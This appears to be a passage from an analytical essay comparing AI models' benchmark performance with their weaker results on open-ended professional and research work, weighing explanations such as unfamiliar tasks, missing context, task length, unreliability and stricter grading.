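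Models have done better on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. Industry experts helped to build it from real work, and GPT-5.2 matched their standard soon after the benchmark's release. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* treats this as a failure of the benchmark, since AI's effects on the economy remained muted. That isn't a strong argument, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new tool. GDPval shows that models can satisfy experts on some professional tasks, so the need for human judgment can't by itself explain the poor results elsewhere.

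METR has also begun to test judgment in AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays both results from MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought much more work was needed to understand how. But METR finds that models are improving on its hard-to-score tasks too.

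### What could explain the gap

Five explanations fit at least some of these results, and they have very different implications for general problem-solving ability.

| Explanation | What should narrow the gap | Evidence against general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | Practice on related tasks | Yes, if people do better without such practice |
| Missing context or tools | The files, conversations and software an employee has | No, unless people cope better with the same gaps |
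| Length | Dividing the job into shorter parts | Partly, because big problems require keeping track of a long effort |
| Unreliability | Better checking by the model of its own work | It counts against human-level ability, but not against having some general ability |
| Stricter grading | Marking people's work to the same standard | No |

Length can't be the main cause of Opus 4.6's low automation rate on freelance projects. The model had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the median freelance project takes about 11.5 hours. If only length mattered, Opus 4.6 should have completed roughly half of the projects, but its automation rate was 4.17%.

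**Stricter grading** could explain some of the remaining difference. If human judges reject half of the work that automatic tests accept, as the maintainers did, the expected rate falls from 50% to 25%, which is still six times the actual rate. Judges of design work may be harsher than maintainers of code, but they would have to reject more than 90% of otherwise successful projects to explain the whole gap. Some failures were too basic to blame on harsh judges. In early tests on the index, more than a third of AI projects were incomplete and nearly a fifth had technical problems such as corrupt files, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026).

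**Missing context** matters more inside companies. METR describes a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. If someone who already knows the project needs only 20 minutes, using that person's time as the measure makes both the task and the model's horizon six times shorter, although the model hasn't changed. This may explain part of the discrepancy that Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from models' scores on Epoch's index, which adds uncertainty.

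People who lack context can ask a colleague or remember last week's feedback. The researcher Hausenloy, quoted on The Lowdown Blog, blamed many of the freelance failures on models' lack of long-term memory, and others on weak visual understanding. Poor memory is partly a problem with the software around the model, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, and by October some models were learning from repeated play. Weak visual understanding is a limit of the model itself and counts against its generality. Missing context doesn't explain Fable's cluttered graphic very well, because Fable had the examples it needed.

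To test unfamiliarity separately from grading, researchers need a task that is new to the model but easy to score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one. Models tried to find a training improvement as large as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. A program can measure the gain. The best attempts reached 15% of the published gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

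That is evidence that models struggle with new research even when the result is easy to measure. But the models had to match an idea that had already succeeded, and most researchers trying to match a particular good paper without reading it would fail too. OpenAI's model also failed to solve 94% of the open mathematics problems in its October release, and nobody takes that as proof that it can't do new mathematics. A fair comparison would give human researchers the same starting point and budget.

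Practice explains the wider pattern best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on work that is harder to check might not have sped up similarly. The middle view predicts this pattern, and it explains why the models did best on the well-defined parts of Epoch's work. If practice is the reason, the gap counts against the claim that high exam scores reflect an ability that carries over equally to everything, though training on a wider range of tasks could still close the gap.

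**Unreliability** is the most worrying explanation when the model can't detect its own failure. Astra had all the information it needed to detect that its output limit had spoiled the pilot experiment, and neither an unwritten office rule nor strict marking explains why it didn't. A careful researcher who saw 22% of answers missing would check the set-up before drawing a conclusion. One such mistake doesn't show how often Astra makes them, but to match people at research it would have to catch them as often as a good researcher does.
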